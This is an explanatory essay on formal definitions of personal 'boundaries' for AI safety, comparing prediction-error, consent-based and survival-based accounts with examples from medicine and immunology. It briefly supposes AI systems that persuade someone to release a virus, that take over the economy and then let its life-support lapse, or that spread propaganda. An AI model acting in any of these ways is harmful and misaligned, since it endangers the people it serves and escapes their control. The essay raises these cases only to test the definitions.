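Prediction error measures surprise, and good things can be surprising. When the first vaccinated patient was exposed to smallpox and stayed well, a model based on everyone who had lived before would have predicted illness. An open model that included the contents of the needle could have predicted health. The vaccine therefore created a gap between the two models, just as the poison did. The gap doesn't depend on the injection, because a new kind of pill that cured a fatal disease would also create one.

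New ideas raise a similar difficulty. An argument that nobody has made before may lead a listener to act as no earlier listener did. If the sealed model sorts speech only into familiar kinds, it will miss the change. A defender could reply that the model should be more general and include the fact that people change their minds when they hear good reasons. The new argument then causes no special error. But such a model would also include the fact that people tend to believe confident liars.

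Old tricks pass the test. Suppose a stranger offers to sell Ana a brass ring, claiming that it's gold and that he just found it in the street. Swindlers have done this for generations, so a good sealed model can predict roughly how often people pay. Ana can't tell brass from gold, so information about the ring's metal doesn't improve the open model's prediction of her choice, and the gap is zero.

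A harm can even score lower as it becomes more common. Suppose that poisoners cook half of all the soup in a town. The sealed model for that town gives good soup and poisoned soup a probability of one half each, so either one opens a gap of 1 bit. If poisoners cook 999 bowls in 1,000, an honest cook's soup opens a gap of 10 bits and the poisoners' soup opens almost none.

A defender could base the model on a healthier town, but someone would then have to decide which towns are healthy. A critic of Critch's formula raised the general problem in 2025, using Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns glide around. If the assumed histories contain only one gliding pattern in an empty world, many arbitrary ways of dividing up that world will look like boundaries, because so little happens. Adding bullets for the pattern to dodge removes these accidental boundaries, but someone has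 to judge which dangers to add. The critic proposed including the histories that stable mechanisms in the world could produce, such as a gun that fires in random directions. This would narrow the choice but wouldn't exclude the ring trick, because swindlers are also a stable mechanism.

### Attacks through the expected entrance

Vladimir Nesov, a reader who writes on AI alignment, warned Lakin that an attacker could hijack a person through the expected channels. In the discussion below *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin agreed and hoped that a later proposal would deal with the problem.

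davidad's definition meets part of the objection. A hijacking that relied on some unheard-of stimulus would exceed operating conditions, even if it came through the eyes. An attacker who uses only ordinary remarks is harder to catch.

Suppose each of 20 remarks has a typical effect, multiplying the listener's odds of agreeing to something by 1.5. A listener who starts with a 1% chance of agreeing has odds of 1 to 99. After all 20 remarks, the odds are about 34 to 1, or a 97% chance. The sealed model predicts the effect of every remark correctly, so there is no gap at any step. Only the selection of remarks is unusual, and that happens in the listener's surroundings, which the sealed model doesn't describe. The operating conditions could include a limit on one-sided sequences, but an enthusiastic friend or a public health campaign might exceed it too.

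Nesov also described an attack that needs no harmful message. A person who tries to understand a hostile environment builds a model of it in their mind, and that model might take over their thinking. This would be like writing a malicious program from clues and guesses and running it at home. Nesov thought this would be more the defender's fault, but he doubted that humans understand their own minds well enough to rule it out.

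His practical solution was to live inside a sealed computation that contains only safe things, possibly until one has grown up enough to take input. This is more drastic than davidad's ban, since it would cut a person off from every outside influence, including teachers and friends. Alternatively, he allowed for an environment that shows the person some form of kindness. But the amount of information an environment sends people doesn't measure how kindly it treats them.

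### The reply from limited scope

davidad can answer many of these objections by recalling that he wanted boundaries to prevent killing and pandemics, not every swindle. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), reported his hope that such limited rules could keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution.

*Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes davidad on a "night watchman", a system that can credibly threaten force but perhaps should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) independently proposes a similar role for a superintelligent AI, which would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave individual murders to the police.

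The reply succeeds against the ring trick and the bad trade, because we can prohibit releasing a plague without a theory of honest selling. It also handles some harmful persuasion. If an AI system talks a person into releasing a virus, the victims' bodies stop behaving as the sealed model predicts, so the system's act pierces the victims' boundaries even though its words didn't pierce the boundary of the person it persuaded.

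But even a limited rule has to exclude the disasters it is meant to prevent, and some of these can happen without anything piercing the boundary. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Everyone dies, although the AI has only stopped helping. Davidad's verdicts on the withheld cure and the destroyed food imply that this is not a violation, but his positive goals would prohibit it because they require the AI to keep supplying food and water. The guarantee of survival therefore depends on those goals as well as on the boundary, and the goals come from knowing what people need to live.

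Influence is also difficult to leave out at this scale. Neyman's night watchman would have to prevent underhanded negotiation between countries, including extortion. A commenter on his essay thought that propaganda by a superintelligent system could still be catastrophic, and that telling legitimate from illegitimate influence would be harder than most of the watchman's other judgments.

In a July 2025 comment on Neyman's essay, Lakin was still directing readers to davidad's work on boundaries. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), davidad has since left the research programme he founded and thinks its original premise, that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, has failed. Without such coordination, a ban on messages from superhuman systems would bind only the developers who chose to adopt it.

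He has also changed his emphasis on the value of boundaries. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026), he still calls separate individuals an important approximation for many purposes, but he now locates all value and meaning in the overlap between systems. The prediction-error definition could permit much of that overlap, including most conversation and teaching, but only because it is familiar.

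## The view that a violation overrides the system's own decisions

davidad's definition treats surgery on a willing patient as piercing, because it takes no account of the patient's agreement. Critch had outlined a different way to tell welcome crossings from violations in 2022. On his account, an outside influence violates a system's boundary if it overrides the system's own decisions. A system that decides to open up can then let a great deal in without suffering a violation.

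### Two paramecia

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) gives the example of two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, single-celled organisms that sometimes join up and exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary. If Alex does so without disrupting Bailey's decision rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

Infiltration is high during the exchange. Suppose Alex passes on one of four equally likely versions of a gene, and the version is the only thing an observer of Bailey can't predict. The gene enters without first showing up on Bailey's perception side, so infiltration is 2 bits. If a scientist instead uses a needle to inject one of the same four versions through Bailey's closed membrane, infiltration is also 2 bits. By Critch's criterion, only the injection is a violation, because Bailey's decision rule opened the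 membrane for the exchange but not for the needle.

Measuring amounts of information could not give this result. Suppose half of a hospital's patients say yes to an operation and half say no. One surgeon operates only on those who say yes, and another operates only on those who say no. For both surgeons, a patient's answer and whether the patient is operated on share 1 bit of information. Swapping "yes" and "no" leaves every amount of information unchanged, but the second surgeon is committing assault. Critch's criterion therefore needs a way to say which states of a system count as opening up, which a flow-based definition lacks.

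His mathematics doesn't provide this. Critch measures how badly a decision rule describes a system by comparing the rule's probabilities for the next inside and actions with the true ones. One measure he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average number of extra bits of surprise that come from using the wrong probabilities. With this measure, the smallest average error that any decision rule r can achieve at one step equals the infiltration at that step:

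min over r of E[ KL( true probabilities ‖ r ) ] = I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

The best rule averages over all the surroundings Bailey might be in, and infiltration is exactly the information that this average leaves out. The rule gives each version of the gene a probability of one quarter in both the exchange and the injection, so its error is 2 bits in both cases. This error measures how much information got in, but not whether Bailey let it in. To find that out, an observer has to look at the step before the crossing and judge whether Bailey's own workings opened the membrane.

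Critch describes opening up as one of the "funky things" that living systems sometimes do. A reader replied that this was like finding it odd that people sometimes get out of their cars. The reader sees boundaries as tools for coordination and thinks people who overuse them end up lonely. This objection doesn't change the verdict on the paramecia, but it does raise doubt about the default. A crossing might require a prior decision to open up or only the absence of a refusal, and the difference matters for anyone who can't make decisions.

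### Permission for a purpose

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad rated Critch's full idea of boundary protocols above his own approach, if someone could make it work. Lakin summarized the idea as an agent finding the right protocol and following it, which would make all its cooperation with other agents safe.

A simple protocol for surgery could work as follows. The surgeon describes the operation, and the description affects the patient's perception side. The patient decides, and the answer appears on the action side. If the answer is yes, the protocol permits the surgeon to cut and the infiltration that follows. If the patient withdraws the answer before the operation, the permission ends. Specifying what the patient has agreed to is harder than setting out these steps.

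The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that people consent to an act under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles to check for cancer hasn't agreed to the same touch for the doctor's pleasure. The pressure on his skin may be identical in both cases, so a measurement at his boundary wouldn't reveal the difference.

Critch makes a similar point about an electrician. By default, the owner of a home controls whether the electrician can affect it at all. Once the owner lets the electrician in, the agreed repairs become the new limit, and the electrician should affect the rest of the owner's life only through them. One can write this much as a flow:

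I( rest of the owner's life ; electrician's choices | agreed repairs ) ≈ 0

This excludes an electrician who sneaks back to unplug the living-room heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. But suppose the electrician hacks a broken thermostat so that it emails the owner's mother from the owner's account. The emails result from electrical work on the thermostat, so an observer who counts all such work as repairs will find no forbidden flow. Critch considers this a violation, even if the email only asks her to bring wire cutters, because thermostats aren't supposed to send emails. He doesn't mind if an electrician overhears a phone call about a television series and joins in with a joke. These judgments depend on the purpose of the repair and on what people usually tolerate.

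Critch uses the term "scoped consequentialist" for an agent that pursues a goal within such limits. The limits apply to the result, to how the agent reaches it, and sometimes to what the agent is supposed to think about.

### What informed consent requires

Critch points out that people have already written rules for how science, a powerful non-human institution, should treat them. The rules are in the Belmont Report, a US national commission's 1979 statement of principles for research on human subjects. The report, which the US health department (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

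Philosophers usually add competence, the ability to make the decision. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* gives a longer list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which also includes a recommendation and separates deciding in favour of a plan from authorising it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people must understand what they are authorising, as well as being competent and acting voluntarily.

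Amounts of information can express part of each condition, but never the whole of it:

| Condition | What a flow can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether facts about the operation affect what the patient hears | Whether what the patient hears is true and important |
| Understanding | Whether the patient's beliefs vary with what the doctor says | Whether the patient has it the right way round |
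| Voluntariness | Whether the answer depends on what someone else says or does | Whether that was a threat, a bribe or good advice |
| Competence | Whether the patient's choices respond to new information | Whether they respond sensibly, and how sensibly they need to |
| Authorisation | Whether the operation depends on the patient's answer | Which answer means yes, and to what |

The amount of information a patient's belief shares with a test result does not show whether the patient understood the result. Suppose a test for a disease is equally likely to come back positive or negative, and a patient thinks "positive" means good news. The patient's belief shares 1 bit with the result, just as it would if the patient understood the word. The Belmont Report suggests that researchers sometimes test whether people have understood. A comprehension test would expose the patient's mistake, but only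 because someone marks the answers as right or wrong.

Voluntariness is even harder to define by information flow. Suppose a robber is equally likely to threaten to shoot Ana or not, and she hands over her wallet only if he does. Suppose also that a doctor's scan is equally likely to show a deadly tumour or nothing, and Ana agrees to surgery only if the doctor reports a tumour. Each decision shares 1 bit with what she heard, so this measure doesn't distinguish the coerced decision from the voluntary one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think of coercion, roughly, as demanding consent under threat of leaving the person much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. How well off she ought to be depends on what other people owe her, which isn't a fact about her boundary.

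Milder pressure has no clear limit, even when described in words. The Belmont Report describes a continuum of influences and concludes that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. Poverty adds another difficulty because it can make a bad offer hard to refuse.

### Bad decisions that follow the rule

Critch's decision rule includes none of these conditions, and he stresses that how closely a rule fits a system doesn't measure how well the system decides. Suppose someone buys a brass ring because the seller tells her it is gold and she believes him. Her choice follows from her internal state and what she senses, so a decision rule can describe it perfectly, and nothing has overridden her decision.

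Read literally, the criterion even makes death from the poisoned meal the victim's own decision. The state of her gut lining is enough to predict the poisoning, so the step from that state to organ failure is part of her decision rule. A defender could limit the rule to processes that count as deciding, but would then need an account of how a mind or a cell works when it works properly.

Adding the conditions for informed consent deals with the ring and the poison, since neither victim knew what she was accepting. Addiction is harder, because a smoker may understand the risks and face no threats. The Belmont Report partly helps by describing an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act on the result. A smoker who has decided to quit and then accepts a cigarette fails the second part, at least for the moment, while one who has thought about it and prefers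 to carry on meets both. An observer who sees only that both accept cigarettes can't tell which is which.

The seller of the cigarettes may also be able to predict both of them perfectly, but that alone doesn't make the choices any less theirs. davidad hoped that boundaries could help an AI system treat people as players in a cooperative game, even when it models them well enough to see them as background characters. This is a good reason to keep the idea of a decision separate from unpredictability, but it doesn't settle which decisions are free enough to count.

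Some poor decisions still deserve respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. Current practice forbids doctors to restrain him and operate, though some philosophers have defended forced treatment in similar cases. A refusal can therefore be binding even when it is uninformed, although uninformed consent would not permit an operation. Critch's view explains this asymmetry better than an account based on the patient's benefit would, because it treats the boundary as closed until a sound decision opens it.

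### People who have decided nothing

An unconscious woman arrives at a hospital after a car crash, and nobody knows who she is. She needs a breathing tube within minutes. She hasn't decided to open her boundary, so if every crossing needs such a decision, the doctors must let her die. But if a violation requires a decision to override, nothing done to her while she is unconscious counts as a violation, even if a surgeon tries an experimental procedure on her for his own research.

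Most people would allow the tube and forbid the experiment. Doctors often justify emergency treatment by "presumed consent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings. It could mean that the patient has probably consented silently, which is a fiction if she has never thought about it. Or it could mean that she would probably consent if she were able to decide. The second meaning is more plausible, but it relies on a prediction of what she would decide rather than on a decision she made.

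The same problem lasts longer with babies and people with severe dementia. A reader of Critch's essay asked how boundaries form as a child grows up, and how they fade in someone who loses agency over several years before death. For research, the Belmont Report recommends asking a third party who is likely to understand the person's situation and act in their best interest. The person should still choose as far as they can, and researchers should normally respect their objections. This works reasonably well in practice, but deciding what is in someone's best interest requires judging what is good for them.

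The view also covers too much when crossings are small. People breathe in carbon dioxide that others have breathed out, and governments change traffic rules that affect everyone's risk of injury. Hardly anyone thinks that each person has to agree first. A commenter on davidad's exchange with Lakin asked how much carbon dioxide or alcohol one could give somebody before it became a violation, and couldn't find a single rule. In medicine, consent needs more care when a procedure is riskier, involves a more private part of the body or matters more to the person's life. A rule about overriding decisions would need a similar scale, and somebody would have to decide how much each factor counts.

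### Changing what the boundary admits

Nesov describes membranes, another name for boundaries in this discussion, as filters that let some things in and keep others out. An agent configures and maintains its filter, so manipulation or damage can lead the agent to admit harmful things or to stop maintaining the filter.

This allows an attack in two steps. Suppose a carer spends a year convincing an old man that his daughter steals from him. The old man then decides to leave the carer his house. He understands the will, nobody threatens him, and he signs willingly. Someone who examined only the signing would find nothing wrong, because the carer did the harm earlier, by changing what the man would agree to.

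An inspector could look back over the year for lies, and that would work in this case. But people's willingness to trust always has a history. Parents and teachers also shape what a child will later accept, starting long before the child can consent. The inspector would find many influences on a person's decision rule and would still have to decide which were legitimate.

Critch recognised the difficulty. He treated letting someone change your preferences as a way of opening a boundary, and a profound kind of vulnerability. Beliefs have rules for how they should change with new evidence, such as Bayes' theorem. He wondered where similar rules for preferences could come from, other than people's existing preferences about how their preferences should change. He hoped that the way cells in an embryo open and close channels to one another might suggest some principles. But a principle that describes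 how cells build a body wouldn't by itself show when a carer has taken advantage of an old man.

### What the person would really want

The obvious repair is to ask what each person would really want. The old man would want to know the truth about his daughter, the smoker might want to quit, and the woman from the car crash would want the tube. But it is hard to find this out without assuming the answer.

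Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an AI system that tries to work out people's preferences by watching what they do. They describe a person by two things. A reward function R gives a score to each possible action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. A planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Behaviour π is what comes out:

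p(R) = π

The AI system can observe π, but it has to infer both p and R. Suppose Ana accepts a cigarette whenever someone offers her one. At least four descriptions fit:

| What Ana wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To smoke | Effectively |
| To be a non-smoker | Effectively, except that craving wins when someone offers a cigarette |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit of accepting |
| Never to smoke | By always doing the opposite of what she wants |

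A friend who throws away Ana's cigarettes frustrates her on the first description and may help her on the second. More observation wouldn't settle which description is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the system already knows what she would do in every situation. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour.

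Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the stranger descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description. Habit with no wants is about as short as a description can be, since it adds almost nothing to the behaviour itself. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a description, as in the last row of the table, makes it only a few symbols longer. They then argue, less formally, that a sensible account of human wants and biases would be longer than the shortest alternatives. So the system needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably, which it can't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions.

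An appendix uses the same framework to define when an AI system overrides a person's preferences. The system does so if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those preferences badly. The appendix measures this by regret, the value of the best result the system could have brought about for her minus the value of the result it did bring about. Suppose the system can show Ana a manipulative advert, leave her alone, or take over all her choices and make them perfectly. By her own preferences, the results are worth 3, 8 and 10 points, so the regrets are 7, 2 and 0.

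The advert scores worst, as it should, but leaving Ana alone scores worse than taking complete control of her. The paper acknowledges that its definition has no natural zero, so failing to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her, and that it doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. This is a serious problem for the proposed repair, because Critch's criterion was supposed to protect a system's own decisions, and a rule that protects the person's real preferences instead could justify taking those decisions away.

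### Replies to the result

A critic answered that the argument from simplicity would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and that pair has silly alternatives too, such as a law that lists everything that happens. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to physics. The critic also pointed out that a sensible account of human wants can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour, since that behaviour is complex too. These objections weaken the second half of the argument, which the paper presents as a conjecture, but they don't affect the proof that many pairs of wants and planning fit the behaviour. The critic also suspected that simplicity would prove insufficient for other reasons, including that the simplest account of a brain may not divide neatly into wants and planning.

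Another reply is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She might be calling because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and has judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an observer might be able to tell from its code whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when it expected to win or to lose. With a human Alice, the observer would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

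One could also ask Alice what she wants. But speech is also behaviour, so her answer helps only if the listener assumes that she is honest and knows what she wants. People's accounts of their values can change even with the order of the questions. Still, people judge what others want every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must already share normative assumptions. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong treats attributing preferences as a stance that people take towards someone to find out what would satisfy that person, rather than to predict their behaviour better.

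The result is therefore less of a problem for consent than for the search for real wants. A surgeon asking for a patient's consent has to tell her the truth, check that she has understood and accept a refusal. This requires a few shared assumptions about what words mean and what people owe one another, but not a full account of what the patient values. The doctors treating the unconscious woman have to assume more. They put the tube in because nearly everyone would want to live, and if they found a card in her pocket refusing blood transfusions, they would have a reason to reconsider giving her blood.

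## The view that a violation damages the system's ability to persist

Asking what a system has decided is of little use when the system is one cell in a human body. The cell lets in both viruses and nutrients, so we still need a way to tell them apart without mentioning preferences, a puzzle raised in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*.

Another answer, besides prediction error, is that a crossing is a violation if it damages the system's ability to persist. The nutrient helps keep the cell going, while the virus often wrecks it. Counting bits can't distinguish the two cooks' kitchens, but this criterion can, because nourishment helps a diner survive and poison endangers them.

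### One entrance for cholesterol and viruses

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles of fat and protein. A receptor on the cell's surface binds to a protein on the particle, and the membrane around them folds inwards to form a bubble inside the cell. Acid in the bubble makes the receptor release the particle. The receptor returns to the surface, and the particle goes to a compartment that breaks it down into cholesterol, fatty acids and amino acids.

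Cosset and Denolly (2024), in *Lipoprotein receptors*, review the viruses that use receptors of this kind. Vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, mainly uses the receptor that takes in low-density lipoprotein, or "bad cholesterol". A virus that enters in a bubble escapes digestion by fusing its coat with the bubble's wall, which releases its genes into the cell. Hepatitis C particles carry some of the blood's cholesterol-carrying proteins. Many unrelated viruses rely on such receptors, including the one that causes Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, though for nearly 15 years researchers thought only hepatitis C did.

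Viruses also enter cells by the routes that take in nutrients other than cholesterol. *Metabolic Enzymes in Viral Infection and Host Innate Immunity* notes that viruses often exploit nutrient receptors, and *Cells under siege* describes how some get in through the receptor for iron. *Current concepts regarding the HTLV-1 receptor complex* sets out the evidence that HTLV-1, a virus that infects white blood cells, uses the protein that lets in glucose.

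An observer at the membrane could tell a virus from a cholesterol particle by its shape, but could only know which was dangerous by learning what each does once inside.

### Violating a boundary and dissolving it

In February 2024 Lakin distinguished violating a boundary from dissolving it, two things he had previously conflated. A system can still defend and manage its boundary after a violation, but dissolution destroys its capacity to do so. For example, injecting harmless saline into someone's arm without permission is a violation, while injecting a deadly poison is a dissolution. Stealing an object from a house and illegally crossing a country's closed border are also violations, whereas burning down the house and overthrowing the government are dissolutions. Lakin thought that preventing dissolution mattered more for keeping agents safe.

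A reader asked whether enough violations could add up to a dissolution. Someone might force saline on a person several times a day, or steal so regularly that the victim could never build up possessions. No single act would do much damage, so a rule applied to each act separately would not capture the total damage.

The distinction also shows a gap in the persistence view, which doesn't count the unwanted saline injection as a violation because it doesn't damage the victim's ability to persist. Most people would still say that the person who gave the injection wronged the victim, and Lakin also calls it a "violation".

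### Measuring what information does for survival

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who work on the physics of information, have a way to connect bits with survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, set out to define meaningful information, and not harm. They call information "semantic" if a system needs it to go on existing. The basic version of their test has four steps:

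1. Choose a system, an environment, a length of time τ and a viability function V, which gives a number for how fully the system still exists.
2. Let the system and its environment run for the time τ, and record V.
3. Go back to the start and scramble the correlations between the two. Each part keeps its own statistics, but the state of one no longer gives any information about the state of the other.
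4. Run them again for the same time, and compare the results.

In symbols, scrambling replaces the joint probability of system state x and environment state y with the product of their separate probabilities:

p(x, y) → p(x) p(y)

The value of the information is then

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. Scrambling puts each bird in a forest that doesn't match its memories. There are as many birds and hiding places as before, and the memories are just as detailed, but more birds starve within the year, so the information was valuable. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble in a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. A hurricane's information about its surroundings also has low value, though this is less obvious. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but one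 moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is about as likely to survive the next hour.

Only some of a system's information may matter to its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1 bit of information about which of two places holds food and 1,000 bits about things that never affect it. They scramble different parts of this information to find the smallest amount they can leave intact without changing viability, which here is 1 bit. In a slightly more complex simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, close enough to eat at once if the food is in any of the middle three. It begins with 2.32 bits about the food's position but needs only 1.37, because it gains nothing from telling those three places apart.

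Information can also have negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. Scrambling this information would help the bacterium, because it would then sometimes reach food by accident.

In the earlier example of the forager and his guides, half of all mushrooms are deadly, and the forager eats whatever the guide calls safe. His viability is his chance of being alive that evening, assuming that nothing but a mushroom can kill him. Scrambling pairs each mushroom with what the guide said about a different mushroom.

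| Guide | Bits shared by belief and mushroom | Survival | Survival after scrambling | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 100% | 75% | +25 points |
| Always wrong | 1 | 50% | 75% | −25 points |
| Always says "safe" | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Under this view, the honest guide and the liar get opposite signs, even though they scored the same on every count of bits. But the guide who always says "safe" scores zero, because his word never varies and so has no correlation to scramble.

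To detect the harm done by the guide who always says "safe", one has to compare the forager's survival with and without the guide. Suppose a forager without a guide avoids unknown mushrooms and always survives. The guide who always says "safe" then lowers his survival rate by 50 points, as the liar does, and the perfect guide doesn't lower it. This comparison no longer measures information. It also shows a 5-point loss from a sincere guide who is right nine times in ten, so it detects damage whether or not anyone has done wrong.

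### Tests in simulated organisms

Researchers have since tried the measure on several simulated systems. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that burns fuel as it moves across a plane, turns towards any food it detects and dies when the fuel runs out. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime. They blurred its sense of direction by 200 different amounts and ran the simulation 10,000 times for each.

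Small errors had little effect, but beyond a threshold the forager began to miss its food and lifetimes fell steeply. The threshold depends only on how far the forager can reach and how far it can sense. If it senses twice as far as it reaches, it can be wrong by up to 30 degrees either way without missing, and it needs about 2.6 bits each time it detects food. The threshold was the same when the forager used other search strategies.

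Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, simulated a bacterium that follows a moving source of food around a small grid. The bacterium could normally count up to nine nutrients nearby. The researchers lowered this limit and recorded the share of bacteria still alive after 200 steps. When food was scarcest, bacteria that could count only to three kept at least 90% of the normal survival rate. When there was more food, they had to count to four, because a sensor with a low limit reads its maximum everywhere near the source, so its reading doesn't show which way the food lies.

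These results support the claim that one can distinguish useful from useless information by its effect on survival. But they come from simple simulated worlds, where the programmers decided what kills the organism. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), a survey co-written by Kolchinsky, lists synthetic cells and self-copying molecules as possible subjects for laboratory tests. Even a successful test would not settle whether a crossing is wrong because it reduces viability.

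### What the immune system attacks

Immunologists have had a similar argument about real bodies. The traditional theory, which began with Frank Macfarlane Burnet, is that the immune system attacks foreign material and tolerates the body's own tissue. During development, the body removes most of the immune cells that would attack its own tissue, and the immune cells that remain respond to intruders. Like a measure of total flow, this theory treats foreign origin as the sign of a threat.

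The theory that the immune system responds to foreign material has trouble explaining everyday cases. People eat foreign protein at every meal, and most never develop an allergy to it. *How tissue injury alarms the immune system* asks why a pregnant woman doesn't reject her fetus, when half of its inherited markers come from the father, why a nursing mother's body accepts milk proteins that it never made in childhood, and why brushing one's teeth, which often lets bacteria into the blood, doesn't cause sepsis. According to *Trauma is danger*, the theory also explains tumours, autoimmune disease and injury poorly, since in all three the trouble comes from the body's own tissue.

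In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to damage. Injured cells release molecules that act as an alarm, whether the cause was a microbe or a fall. *Living in a Hostile World* quotes her 2002 description of the immune system as "more concerned with entities that do damage than with those that are foreign". The bacteria in a healthy gut are foreign but cause no injury, so the body can live with them. The same bacteria can kill if the bowel tears and they spill into the abdomen.

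Some of the evidence fits her model well. Injury can set off inflammation without any infection. *Immune Tolerance Regulation Is Critical to Immune Homeostasis* explains that T cells, which direct and carry out much of the immune response, need more than contact with a foreign molecule to become active. On the danger model, they become tolerant of the molecule if there is no alarm signal. Cells that die in the body's normal, orderly way don't send alarm signals.

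Critics have two main complaints about the danger model. *The danger theory*, a review of the model after two decades, doubts that it was as new as Matzinger suggested, because Charles Janeway had already replaced "foreign" with "foreign and infectious". *Cognitive and Memory Functions in Plant Immunity* objects that nobody has defined "danger" in molecular terms, which makes it hard to predict when the immune system will respond. If danger meant only "whatever sets off a response", the model would be true by definition and would predict nothing. Foreignness still matters, since immune cells carry receptors for molecules typical of microbes. *The Danger Model Approach to the Pathogenesis of the Rheumatic Diseases* accepts that Matzinger's model may add to the older one instead of replacing it.

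A living body doesn't have to treat every crossing as an attack, because it can let in a great deal and watch for harm. This is a useful lesson for the persistence view, but the immune system's alarm responds to damage that has already happened, while persistence concerns the future. A young tumour may injure little around it and raise no alarm, although it will kill the patient if it grows. Conversely, a kidney transplant injures tissue and may provoke an immune attack on the new organ, even though the patient needs it to live.

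### Safer and still wronged

The persistence view handles some cases that the other views could not. Burning all of a person's food sources lowers their chance of survival, even if nobody touches the person. An AI system that takes over the economy and then stops maintaining it also lowers people's chance of survival, if the comparison is with a world in which people had kept control. The view would also serve much of davidad's limited purpose, since anything that kills most of humanity drastically lowers its viability.

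This view works badly when someone protects a person's life at the expense of other things that matter. A doctor vaccinates a patient who refuses vaccines by saying the injection contains vitamins. A husband locks his wife in a comfortable house, where she is safe from traffic and most infections. A government sterilises women without their consent, which spares them the risk of dying in childbirth. Each of these acts could raise the victim's life expectancy, and if it did, it would not be a violation under this view.

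Defenders could broaden the definition of viability. Bartlett and colleagues list survival, growth and replication among organisms' own goals. If viability included the capacity to have children, forced sterilisation would reduce it. But so would sterilisation that a woman had chosen because she wanted no more children, and the measure would give both the same score.

This view also has the opposite problem of counting some freely chosen acts as violations. A woman who gives her brother a kidney accepts a small risk of dying and a life with one kidney. Her surgeon lowers her viability, so by this measure he violates her boundary. So does a guide who takes a climber up a dangerous mountain at her request. One could exempt risks that people accept freely, but that brings back all the questions about consent.

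A rule against lowering viability is at least less dangerous than an instruction to raise it, which would give an AI system a reason to lock up every climber. The rule wouldn't require the system to do that, but it wouldn't forbid it either.

### Choosing the system, the measure and the time

Someone also has to choose whose persistence counts. In *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025) applied Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method to a model of a cancer cell taking in a drug, with the aim of lowering the cell's viability. They found that releasing about 2,900 drug particles per second brought viability almost to its minimum, and that raising the rate to 4,000 lowered it little further. The drug damages the cell's ability to persist, just as a poison damages a person's, but nobody calls chemotherapy a violation of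 the tumour. The equations don't include the reason for treating the two cases differently.

HTLV-1 shows why the choice of system matters. The virus makes infected white blood cells multiply, and in a small minority of people this leads to leukaemia decades later. An infected cell may leave more descendants than it otherwise would, while the person dies. On a much larger scale, *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the measure to a simulated planet and the life on it. A change that made the whole biosphere more stable could still wipe out a particular species, including ours. Lakin's essay chooses by proposing boundaries for the beings that humanity values, which is sensible but relies on values from the start.

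Whether an event counts as damage can depend on how long afterward survival is measured. Suppose an operation kills 2 patients in 100 within a month and cures the rest. Without it, the disease kills nobody in the first month but 40 in 100 within five years. The operation lowers survival at one month from 100% to 98%, but raises survival at five years from 60% to 98%. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the relevant time spans for humans run from about a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, to about a hundred years. That range includes both one month and five years, so people can still disagree about which to use.

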